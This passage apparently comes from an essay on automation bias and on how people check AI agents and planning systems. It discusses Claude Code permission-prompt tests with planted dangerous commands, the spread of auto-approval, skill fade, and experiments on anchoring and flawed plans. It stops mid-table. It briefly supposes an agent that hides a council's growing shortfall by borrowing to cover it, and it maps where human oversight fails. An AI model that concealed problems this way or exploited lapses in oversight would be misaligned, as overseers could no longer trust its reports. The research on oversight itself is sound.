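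Their objection weakens the flight-simulator evidence. Parasuraman and colleagues measured how many failures people detected, but did not specify how serious a missed malfunction was compared with poor steering, so a participant might have been right to concentrate on flying the aircraft. The difference between the groups could also be reasonable, because a routine whose reliability changes every ten minutes deserves closer watching than one whose reliability is constant. The experiment shows that people miss more failures when automation is steady, but not how much of this comes from misjudging how closely to watch it.

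Bainbridge argues that checking becomes harder as the machine gets better than its reviewer, which gives people another reason to check less. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure that it is working, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". A computer can take more factors into account and apply more exact criteria, so the operator can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is also unclear which decision to accept when the operator's differs from the computer's.

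Suppose the system is wrong about 1 per cent of well fields and the water engineer is wrong about 10 per cent, independently of the system. The chance that only the system is wrong is 0.01 × 0.90, or 0.9 per cent. The chance that only the engineer is wrong is 0.10 × 0.99, or 9.9 per cent. When one of them is right and the other wrong, the mistake is therefore hers 11 times out of 12, so most of her objections will be false alarms. After investigating a few of those, she may stop raising objections, because the work won't feel worthwhile to her. It may well be worth investigating all 12 cases, though, since finding the system's one error could save £1 million.

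Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. Bainbridge notes that a controller may compensate for the fault until it is too large to control, so the operator sees normal readings for most of that time. An agent that revises the council's plan every month could do the same by borrowing a little more to cover each shortfall.

### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents provide evidence of how people check AI systems in everyday use, because a user may have to make dozens of decisions a day. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, the user sees each command in a permission prompt and approves or refuses it.

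Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people review permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

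Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with attention fading when nearly every prompt is harmless. But Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing it, part of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than fading attention.

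Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures to justify replacing most permission prompts with its own automated check, and that case looks stronger the worse human reviewers do. The testers also had little reason to be careful. They worked in an environment set up for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a command had deleted a file. With L close to zero, checking would not be worth the effort under the formula. Developers working on their own projects have more to lose and might catch more. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and the testers knew they were being evaluated, so they might have done even worse with a subtle error on an ordinary working day.

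Data from real use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone can't show this, because if 99 per cent of commands are harmless, a user who studies every one should approve 99 per cent. The planted commands are much better evidence because the right response to them was always to refuse.

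Users' settings are also evidence, since someone who turns off the permission prompts has stopped reviewing commands one by one. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands through without a prompt. About 5 per cent of users had allowed every command, and another 43 per cent had rules so broad that Anthropic considers them practically equivalent to allowing everything. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed.

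Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual commands. The formula helps explain the difference. Checking takes less effort overall because the user reads one plan instead of dozens of prompts, and a mistake in the plan would spoil all the work that follows. A plan is also more likely than a single command to contain something the user doesn't want.

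That is some evidence against the fear that people will accept whole plans without looking, but users can reject a plan without finding an error in it. A user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach or has just thought of something to add, and getting a new version takes very little effort. Anthropic doesn't report whether the rejected plans were worse than the accepted ones. A software plan is also usually much shorter than the council's several hundred pages, and its reader often knows the software and set the goal herself.

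### Less oversight or different oversight

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of their sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

Over the same range of experience, users interrupted the agent more often. In Anthropic's data, users with around ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users about 9 per cent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

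Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people oversee the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. A council might similarly stop approving every purchase order and visit the building site once a week instead.

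The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical account of the same data, noting that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted. The rise in interruptions is small in absolute terms, four turns in every 100, while full auto-approval spreads to another fifth of sessions. Uninterrupted turns don't necessarily reflect neglect, because a user may have watched closely and seen nothing wrong, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

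Many interruptions aren't checks. Anthropic had its own model sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step herself or had changed her mind about the task. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or a correction in about 3 per cent of turns.

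Anthropic mentions other explanations for the rise. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input however closely users watch the agent. The default settings also steered new users towards approving each action, so some of the later change may come from people changing those settings to suit their taste. People are probably also more likely to reach 750 sessions if the agent has worked well for them, so the figures may partly compare different people instead of tracking changes in the same people's habits.

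Some of the data fit a sensible decline in checking. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks Anthropic staff gave it doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If p has fallen, then by the formula, people should intervene less.

Other figures suggest that people's trust grows gradually, and not only when models improve. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, so Anthropic infers that better models can't be the whole explanation, and that experienced users may have been building up trust and attempting more ambitious work. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast.

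Human involvement was also lower where the work was more complex. Anthropic studied actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Some human involvement was found in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, compared with 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably overestimates, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. If complex tasks go wrong more often and do more harm when they do, people were checking least on the tasks where checks would have been most useful. But approving each step takes time and effort, and a complex task may have hundreds of steps.

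The experienced users review fewer individual actions because they use auto-approval. The number of interruptions doesn't show whether their watching makes up for this. A direct test would plant a harmful action in sessions that run without approval and count how often the user steps in before it takes effect. The test that Anthropic reported in August planted commands only in permission prompts, so "different oversight" remains a plausible reading that neither publication tested directly.

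Even if the reading is correct for programmers, it may not apply to a council. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run it, compare versions and review it before release. It says the shift may be slower or take another form where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Mistakes may also be harder to reverse, since a programmer who interrupts an agent after ten minutes can usually undo the damage, while a council that steps in halfway through building a reservoir has already spent much of the money.

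### How skill fades without practice

We have assumed so far that the reviewer can find errors when she looks carefully. But people who leave a task to a machine get less practice at it, so they may become worse at finding errors (a lower d) even when they check with full attention.

Bainbridge explains why this matters most in an emergency. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct for it. These skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring an automatic controller may now perform like an inexperienced operator. Yet the expert has to take over when something has gone wrong and the task demands more skill than usual.

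Knowledge also fades without use, like a school subject that someone passed an exam in and never thought about again, in Bainbridge's comparison. She adds that people develop knowledge of a process only by applying what they know and seeing whether it works, so classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. In manually controlled plants, they would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system hasn't had that preparation.

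Some operators seem to have resisted automation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched the process back to manual. She connects this with how much skill matters to people, including the confidence of knowing they could take over if they had to.

Evidence from medicine suggests that such a loss could begin quickly. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

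The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of unassisted examinations before AI was introduced (226 of 795) and in 22.4 per cent afterwards (145 of 648). This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21 per cent in relative terms. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower in the later period.

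The doctors may have lost skill, or they may have come to rely on the marks and looked less carefully without them. Either would lower d. But the review also gives explanations that have nothing to do with AI. Budzyń and colleagues didn't assign patients at random, and they observed only one country for two short periods. If the clinics used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, for example, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find.

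Later publications have treated the result as a warning, not a settled finding. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary on colonoscopy in patients whose stool test has shown blood, advises readers to interpret the result cautiously but accepts that AI may change how doctors behave.

Training with AI may even improve beginners' skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) used past records to compare six doctors, some trained with AI and others conventionally. The AI-trained doctors did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. Six doctors are too few to show much, since one unusually good trainee could account for the difference. But the finding fits Bainbridge's point about feedback. A machine that marks growths can show a beginner what to look for, while an expert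 already knows this and so has less to learn from the machine and more skill to lose.

The council's check on the well field would still be worthwhile after a loss as large as the one in the Polish study. If d fell by 21 per cent, from 0.5 to about 0.4, and the true error rate was 1 per cent, the check would be worth almost £4,000 and cost £2,000. It would cost more than it was worth only if d fell below 0.2.

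That could happen when the experts leave. Bainbridge reported concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations wouldn't have. The council's hydrologist learned to estimate yields by doing it for years and then seeing how much water the wells produced. Her successor may have only ever read the system's estimates. If he finds one error in ten, d is 0.1, and the same check is worth £1,000, which is less than it costs. By the formula, the council should then cancel the check, although the system makes as many errors as before.

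## How an AI's answer replaces a person's own reasoning

A reviewer who has only ever read a system's estimates has little to compare the next one with. An experienced reviewer can have the same problem if she reads the system's answer before working out her own. Suppose a planning system estimates that a city needs 60 million litres a day of new water capacity. The water engineer reads the figure, moves her own estimate towards it, stops looking for evidence against it, and signs the report more confident than she would have been alone. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but mostly on tasks much smaller than reviewing a whole plan.

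### Following a computer against accurate gauges

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. In *Automation*, a report to NASA that appears to describe the same experiment, Skitka writes that eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when they passed marked points on a map or when a gauge went into the red.

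A computer aid announced these events to half of the students and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

Students without the aid missed 3 per cent of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 41 per cent. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, even though the evidence against each one was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

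Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because it announced many events that people would otherwise have missed. They also underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it had announced 81 per cent of events when it had announced 94 per cent. So they over-relied on it without over-trusting it, which fits Skitka's view that people follow machines mainly to save effort. Students who said that the aid had let them offload responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds, but they said so afterwards and may have been explaining their mistakes.

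### How the first answer anchors judgement

Anchoring is the tendency of a first figure to pull later judgements towards it. Suppose the water engineer's meter readings are consistent with any need between 30 and 52 million litres a day, and she would have estimated 40 million without the plan. If she starts from the plan's 60 million, she may lower it only until it looks plausible, and settle on 52 million. She could truthfully say that she had corrected the system's figure using her own data.

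Making her own estimate first would probably give the engineer some protection from bad advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) note in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that people in advice experiments typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate. The engineer would move from 40 million to about 47 million. Psychologists usually regard this as a fault, because people would often do better to move halfway, but it limits the damage from a bad adviser. A council that asks a system for a complete plan loses this protection.

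### Why the search for other evidence stops

The engineer could correct a bad anchor by looking for evidence against it. The students who obeyed a wrong instruction in the flight task may not have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and believed the computer instead. Skitka tried to find out which by making the gauges impossible to overlook.

Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane with two engines when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, but the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, and when one source was more reliable, most students followed it. Two similar studies, about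 a car and a nuclear power plant, found no general preference for the computer either.

Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had mostly failed to look at the gauges. If so, a council could prevent many errors by printing the well logs next to the system's estimate. But a student reading a story has no joystick to operate, and the story states the conflict explicitly. A council reading well logs would have to notice for itself that they contradict page 212.

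Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people can follow an aid's wrong answer even after looking at the information they need to check it. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. Most of the students had an aid that diagnosed faults, and they could check each diagnosis by opening a few readings. When the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 students followed it. Of these, 11 had opened every reading they needed to check it, and seven had skipped some.

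The students who caught the error had spent much longer than usual on the readings that didn't fit, while those who followed the wrong diagnosis had spent no extra time on them. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that the students still went through the checks they had learned but no longer paid attention to the results. The numbers are small, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which they stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked participants what they had seen. The results suggested that some participants had checked incompletely, some had checked without paying attention, and some had known about the contrary evidence and dismissed it. Skitka's explanation therefore covers only part of the problem, and a record that a reviewer opened the well logs doesn't show that he paid attention to them.

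An engineer's own account of a decision may not show that an AI's answer replaced his reasoning. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised displays and found that, when describing their decisions, the pilots were likely to "remember" cues that they had expected but that were absent. An engineer might likewise misremember the logs as supporting the AI's plan.

### Reasoning problems with a hidden error

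The flight aid competed with gauges, but a chatbot's answer can also compete with reasoning the person hasn't done yet. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this in three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They used seven Cognitive Reflection Test problems, in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

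A chatbot based on GPT-4o appeared next to each problem, and participants could consult it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. People with access consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong. People without access solved 45.8 per cent of the problems. People with access solved 71.0 per cent of the problems for which the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5 per cent of those for which it had the wrong one. These last two figures include problems on which they didn't consult it.

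The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how much good reasoning the chatbot displaced, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Wrong advice lowered the share of right answers by 14.3 percentage points, although participants consulted the chatbot on only 52.8 per cent of the problems where its advice was wrong. If the chatbot had no effect when it wasn't consulted, every 100 consultations led to about 27 fewer right answers (14.3 / 0.528). Participants followed the wrong advice in about 80 of those 100 consultations, so they would otherwise have been right in about 27 of the 80 and wrong in the other 53.

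Although this chatbot was wrong half the time, people solved about 51 per cent of the problems with it and 46 per cent without it. Their confidence rose by more than their accuracy, from 65.3 to 77.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, and it didn't fall reliably among people who happened to get more wrong advice. In the third experiment, which measured confidence after each answer, people were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. How sure an engineer feels would therefore be a poor guide to whether the system has misled her.

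The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per problem. Shaw and Nave expected them to rely on the chatbot more, but they consulted it slightly less often than people without a time limit and followed its wrong advice about as often (72.3 per cent against 74.6). Hurried participants did worse overall, and on one problem that everyone had to solve without the chatbot, 32.6 per cent of them were right, compared with 46.9 per cent of the others. Those who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3 per cent of the problems when its answer was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. The quality of an AI system could therefore matter more than usual when a council has to decide quickly.

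In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others. They also accepted right advice slightly more often, so they hadn't simply become suspicious. Shaw and Nave always combined the money with the feedback, so their results can't show which helped.

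Wrong advice still made the motivated participants much less accurate. They solved 64.2 per cent of problems without the chatbot and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong, a drop of about 19 percentage points. The other group's accuracy fell by about 12 points, from 42.4 to 30.7 per cent. The comparison is rough because each person faced only one problem without the chatbot, but a larger drop among people who reason well makes sense, since they get more answers right on their own.

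In the first experiment, each standard-deviation increase in trust in AI was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following the chatbot's wrong advice. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were much less likely to follow it, but this result did not replicate in the second experiment. People who enjoy effortful thinking used the chatbot less, but were not reliably better at rejecting its errors when they did consult it. Participants completed all these measures after the problems, so their experience with the chatbot may have influenced how much they said they trusted AI.

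### Whether "System 3" adds anything

Many psychologists distinguish between fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add a System 3, the reasoning an AI does outside the person's head. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberation. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, such as a calculation, but still judges the result. They regard automation bias as narrower than surrender because it refers to particular errors rather than a general dependence on the machine.

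The older definition of automation bias, using a machine's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing information, already covers most of this. But the flight students could have read the right answer off a gauge, while Shaw and Nave's participants had to work it out. Planners also have to work out answers that no instrument displays, such as the right size for a reservoir, so a term for giving up that reasoning is useful when discussing plans.

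The experiments give less support to the idea of a third cognitive system. None of them included advice from a friend or a textbook, which might have had the same effect. Shaw and Nave also measure surrender crudely. Among consultations in which the chatbot was wrong, they count the 73.2 per cent in which people followed it as surrender, and the 19.7 per cent in which people found the right answer as offloading. This counts a participant as surrendering even if she thought hard and reached the wrong answer of 10 cents herself before seeing the chatbot agree, and it leaves out anyone who copied a right answer without reading the problem.

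Their best argument is that if people followed the chatbot only because they thought it was usually right, they should have stopped once feedback showed them how often it was wrong. Even with financial incentives and feedback, they still followed 58 per cent of its wrong answers. But each person had only about half a dozen chances to learn this, and a chatbot that is right half the time isn't obviously worse than one's own judgement on problems that most people get wrong. To show that this is a new phenomenon, an experiment would need to record people's reasoning and compare how they respond to the same advice from human and artificial sources.

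### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Sometimes the engineer's best answer is that nobody knows how fast the water table will fall. Shaw and Nave didn't measure whether AI makes people less willing to say they don't know, but Marcoccia and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose details that people rarely describe online so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. Participants could answer, say they didn't know, or leave the question blank.

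In the first experiment, people without access to the model declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people with access. The model had failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people declined 44 per cent of the time without the stored answers and 3 per cent with them.

A further experiment, with 812 participants, also measured confidence. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the model and 75.9 with it. People admitted ignorance less often when they had the model, but that can't explain most of this rise. Even if everyone who declined to answer without the model had reported zero confidence, those who did answer would have averaged only about 36.

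| Per 100 questions, no money at stake | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17 | 1 |
| Right | 28 | 10 |
| Wrong | 55 | 89 |

The model's advice produced 34 more wrong answers per 100 questions. In net terms, 16 replaced an "I don't know" and 18 replaced a right answer. Some participants must therefore have given up an answer they knew or could have guessed, rather than only using the advice to fill gaps in their knowledge.

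For other participants in this experiment, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing. If p is a person's chance of being right, answering is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1) cents

on average, so it pays only when p is above one half. People with the model were right 17 per cent of the time, wrong 81 per cent of the time, and lost about 6 cents per question. People without it lost about 1 cent. But those with the model had an average confidence of 73.5, and if they really had been right that often, answering would have been the correct choice. Their mistake was in how sure they felt.

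Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more often, but less so when AI advice was available. This prediction failed in all three experiments that tested it. In the experiment with 812 participants, money did not significantly change how often people declined, with or without AI advice. In the next, the researchers reminded people of the money before every question. The share who declined rose from 32 to 41 per cent without AI advice and from 2 to 8 per cent with it, and the two increases did not differ significantly.

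People with access to the model declined more often when money was involved, but they started from such a low rate that they still declined far less often than people without access. The money also led them to ask for advice less often, 4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27, and they got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI advice changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability to use it.

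In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. Without money at stake, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35 per cent to 1 per cent, so the effect doesn't depend on a person choosing to ask for advice. This is closer to the council's situation, because a plan contains an answer to every question its authors thought of, including those where the engineer would have preferred to say that there was too little data.

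### Which objections the experiments answer

One could reasonably object that it is sensible to follow advice that is usually right. The experiments differ in how well they address this objection.

| | How often the AI or aid was right | What could have exposed an error | What participants could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | 88 of 100 events | accurate gauges and map on the same screen | course credit |
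| Shaw and Nave | about half the time | working through the problem | nothing extra, or 20 cents and a lottery entry per right answer |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | almost never | remembering the film | nothing extra, or 10 cents per right answer |

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know it was. Someone whose usual chatbot is right about most things has some reason to believe it about a turtle. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest question right when the researchers tested them. The film experiments show how much harm a bad adviser can do, but not that people were unreasonable to listen to it.

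The flight task answers the objection better, because the students knew the aid could fail and the gauges could not. Looking at a gauge took their attention off the joystick, but they had been willing to do it when they had no aid. Shaw and Nave's problems are also fairly easy to check. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10, and the two together cost $1.20. Participants had good reason to expect a chatbot to solve such a puzzle, but they could have tested its answer in seconds.

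A second objection is that participants had little to lose, so by the formula for when checking is worthwhile, they had no reason to check. The payments partly answer this objection. Marcoccia's participants earned a base fee of 30 pence, and most of the effect remained even though six right answers could more than double their pay. But 60 cents is still a small stake, and nobody has randomly assigned wrong advice to councils about to borrow money for a dam.

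Another limitation is that Marcoccia and colleagues chose film questions to make the model fail. Shaw and Nave avoided this problem by giving some participants right advice and others wrong advice on the same puzzle. In both studies, however, the advice was wrong far more often than a council would tolerate, so the figures show how people respond to a wrong answer but not how often a wrong plan would get through. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. If they do, much of the change would be an improvement, because people would be giving correct answers where they previously had none.

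Despite these objections, a narrower conclusion seems well supported. When an AI or a computer aid gives a wrong answer, people often follow it even though they could catch the error. With chatbots, they also tend to feel more confident than they would have alone. This evidence all comes from tasks that took seconds or minutes. People may think harder about a plan that will shape their city for ten years, but they will also find it much harder to check than the answers in these tasks.

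### Whether expertise protects

The council's engineer knows far more about water than these participants, most of them students or paid volunteers, knew about their tasks. But professional knowledge didn't help much in an experiment described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the experimenters reminded them that the aircraft had five indicators of an engine fire besides the computer's warning message. When a false fire warning appeared, nearly all of them shut down the engine.

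In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. So they knew the right rule but didn't apply it. A pilot who suspects a fire has good reason to act quickly. The engineer would have more time, but her expertise would protect her only if something prompted her to use it.

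Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. However, the experimenters' attempts to create this feeling made no significant difference, so careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. In another study, Mosier's team found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, so long experience doesn't guarantee care either.

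In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists interpret mammograms with a support system that sometimes gave wrong recommendations. The wrong recommendations significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience, although less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them. Romeo and Conti summarise earlier reviews that similarly found that experience may reduce over-reliance but doesn't remove it. Those reviews also found that people who are confident in their own decision rely less on the machine, which helps experts only if their confidence is justified.

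The form of the advice may also matter. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One reported where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. Compared with having no aid, pilots did better with either one when it was right and worse when it was wrong. The loss from wrong advice was greater with the aid that recommended actions. In the life-support experiment, by contrast, wrong diagnoses misled people about equally often whether or not the aid also proposed the repair. If the result for pilots carries over to planning systems, their errors could be especially harmful, because a plan consists largely of recommended actions.

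A plan also covers more subjects than any one reviewer knows. The water engineer may notice that 60 million litres a day is too high, because she has spent years with the city's meters, but she has little knowledge of her own to check the borrowing schedule against.

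## Why errors in plans escape review

Even a reviewer who knew every subject in a plan could miss a fatal error in the order of its steps by checking them one at a time. Suppose a council's plan schedules 4,000 new homes for year four and the reservoir that will supply them for year six. Both dates are realistic, so the housing officer approves the homes and the water engineer approves the reservoir. The city then has homes without enough water for two years.

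### What a reviewer has to check

To review a plan fully, someone has to check each step, the links between the steps, what the plan leaves out, and whether the plan is aimed at the intended goal.

Checking individual steps is the most familiar part of reviewing a plan, because it resembles checking a single answer. An engineer might, for example, compare the expected yield of a well field with the logs. But small doubts about single steps add up over a long plan. If a plan has 50 steps and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. A reviewer could therefore have good reason to accept each step and still be wrong to conclude that the plan contains no errors.

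The number of possible links between steps grows faster than the number of steps. Fifty steps form 1,225 pairs, and the reviewer has to find the few in which one step affects the other. A city would normally divide the plan among its departments, so a qualified person reviews each step, but often nobody reviews the links. The finance department might approve tax revenue based on a high population forecast while the water department approves pipes based on a low one. Either forecast is defensible alone, but the two are incompatible in the same plan.

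Omissions are even harder to catch, because the reviewer has nothing on the page to object to. The engineer needs her own idea of what building a reservoir involves to notice that the plan has no step for buying water rights from the upstream farmers, and the council asked the system for a plan so that nobody would have to work that out. *Bias through Verifiability* (Hondrich and Ruschemeier, 2023) gives an example from American courts, where judges used a program called COMPAS to assess defendants. The judges didn't know that the severity of the crime was missing from the program's more than 130 inputs, so they probably left it out of their own assessments too. A council could similarly assume that a long plan covers everything the council would have thought of itself.

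A plan can pass all of these checks and still pursue the wrong goal. Suppose the council asks for a secure water supply at the lowest cost, and the system minimises only the city's spending. Its plan relies on every household buying a storage tank. The steps are sound, they fit together, and nothing is missing if the city's budget is all that counts. A reviewer can find this error only by comparing the plan with what the council wanted, which the council may never have written down.

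### Why one task is enough to overload a reviewer

In a flight simulator study by Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught failures well when monitoring was their only task. Many human factors researchers concluded that automation bias occurs only when several tasks compete for attention. If so, a council could solve the problem by relieving one reviewer of all other duties.

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found that automation bias also occurred among people who had only one task. That task was typically diagnosis rather than monitoring, and it was complex to verify. They searched the literature from 1983 to 2015 and kept 40 of 890 papers, including six from health care. In all 40, participants could have checked the automation and could have done the task by hand.

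Hondrich and Ruschemeier explain verification complexity as the number of steps needed to check an output: acquiring information, transforming it, interpreting it and using it. A pilot can check a fire warning by looking at another instrument. To check the yield of a well field, an engineer has to find the logs, convert them to the same units, decide whether the falling water table is a trend or a dry spell, and calculate the yield herself. She can go wrong at any of these steps even if she has no other work that day.

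Some evidence suggests that harder checks cause more automation bias, but it is not strong. Lyell and Coiera warn that few of the studies they reviewed tested automation bias statistically against a control group. They also compared tasks across different studies, so the tasks that were hard to check may have differed from the others in other ways.

In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed prescribing errors that the software had failed to flag and acted on incorrect warnings. Contrary to expectation, they made no more of these errors when tasks were complex or when someone interrupted them. The result is inconclusive, since a complex task can still be easy to check if a drug reference contains the answer. Even errors that are easy to check for can escape review if people don't check. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases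 Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) found that people checked less when they had the software, and that those who checked less made more errors when its advice was wrong.

Hondrich and Ruschemeier argue that the weakest factor limits the whole review. Clear writing doesn't make a plan safer if the reviewer lacks the skill to check it, and skill doesn't help if she has only a day before the vote.

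### Six everyday plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how people review whole plans. The study gave 248 participants six everyday tasks and an agent that wrote a plan, then carried it out in a simulation. The tasks were exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

He and colleagues varied people's involvement in planning and in execution separately, which gave four groups of 60 to 64 people. Half of the participants could edit the plan before the agent began, and the others could not. Within each half, some approved, corrected or replaced each action the agent proposed, and the others only received the result. Participants earned an extra 5 pence for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

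The plans for the alarms, the flights and the trip were sound. The other three had flaws, and each of them could pass a quick reading:

- The currency plan put two transactions, buying 10,000 euros and selling 5,000 dollars, into one main step. The agent turned each main step into a single action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A tutorial had explained this rule to participants.
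- The credit card plan had no step for finding the full card number, although the user had given only the last five digits.
- The repair plan ended with a step for notifying the user, but the agent had no action for that. In the run that the researchers print, it sent the repair request a second time.

Participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. Across the four groups, 75% to 97% of answers were calibrated on tasks with sound plans, compared with 3% to 27% on tasks with flawed plans.

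These figures might suggest that people are good at recognising sound plans and bad at recognising flawed ones. But someone who trusted every plan without reading it would score 1 on the sound plans and 0 on the flawed ones, which is close to what happened. The groups that couldn't edit allow a direct comparison, because everyone in them judged the same plans:

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result with no human involvement |
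|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | flawed | 84% | 0% |
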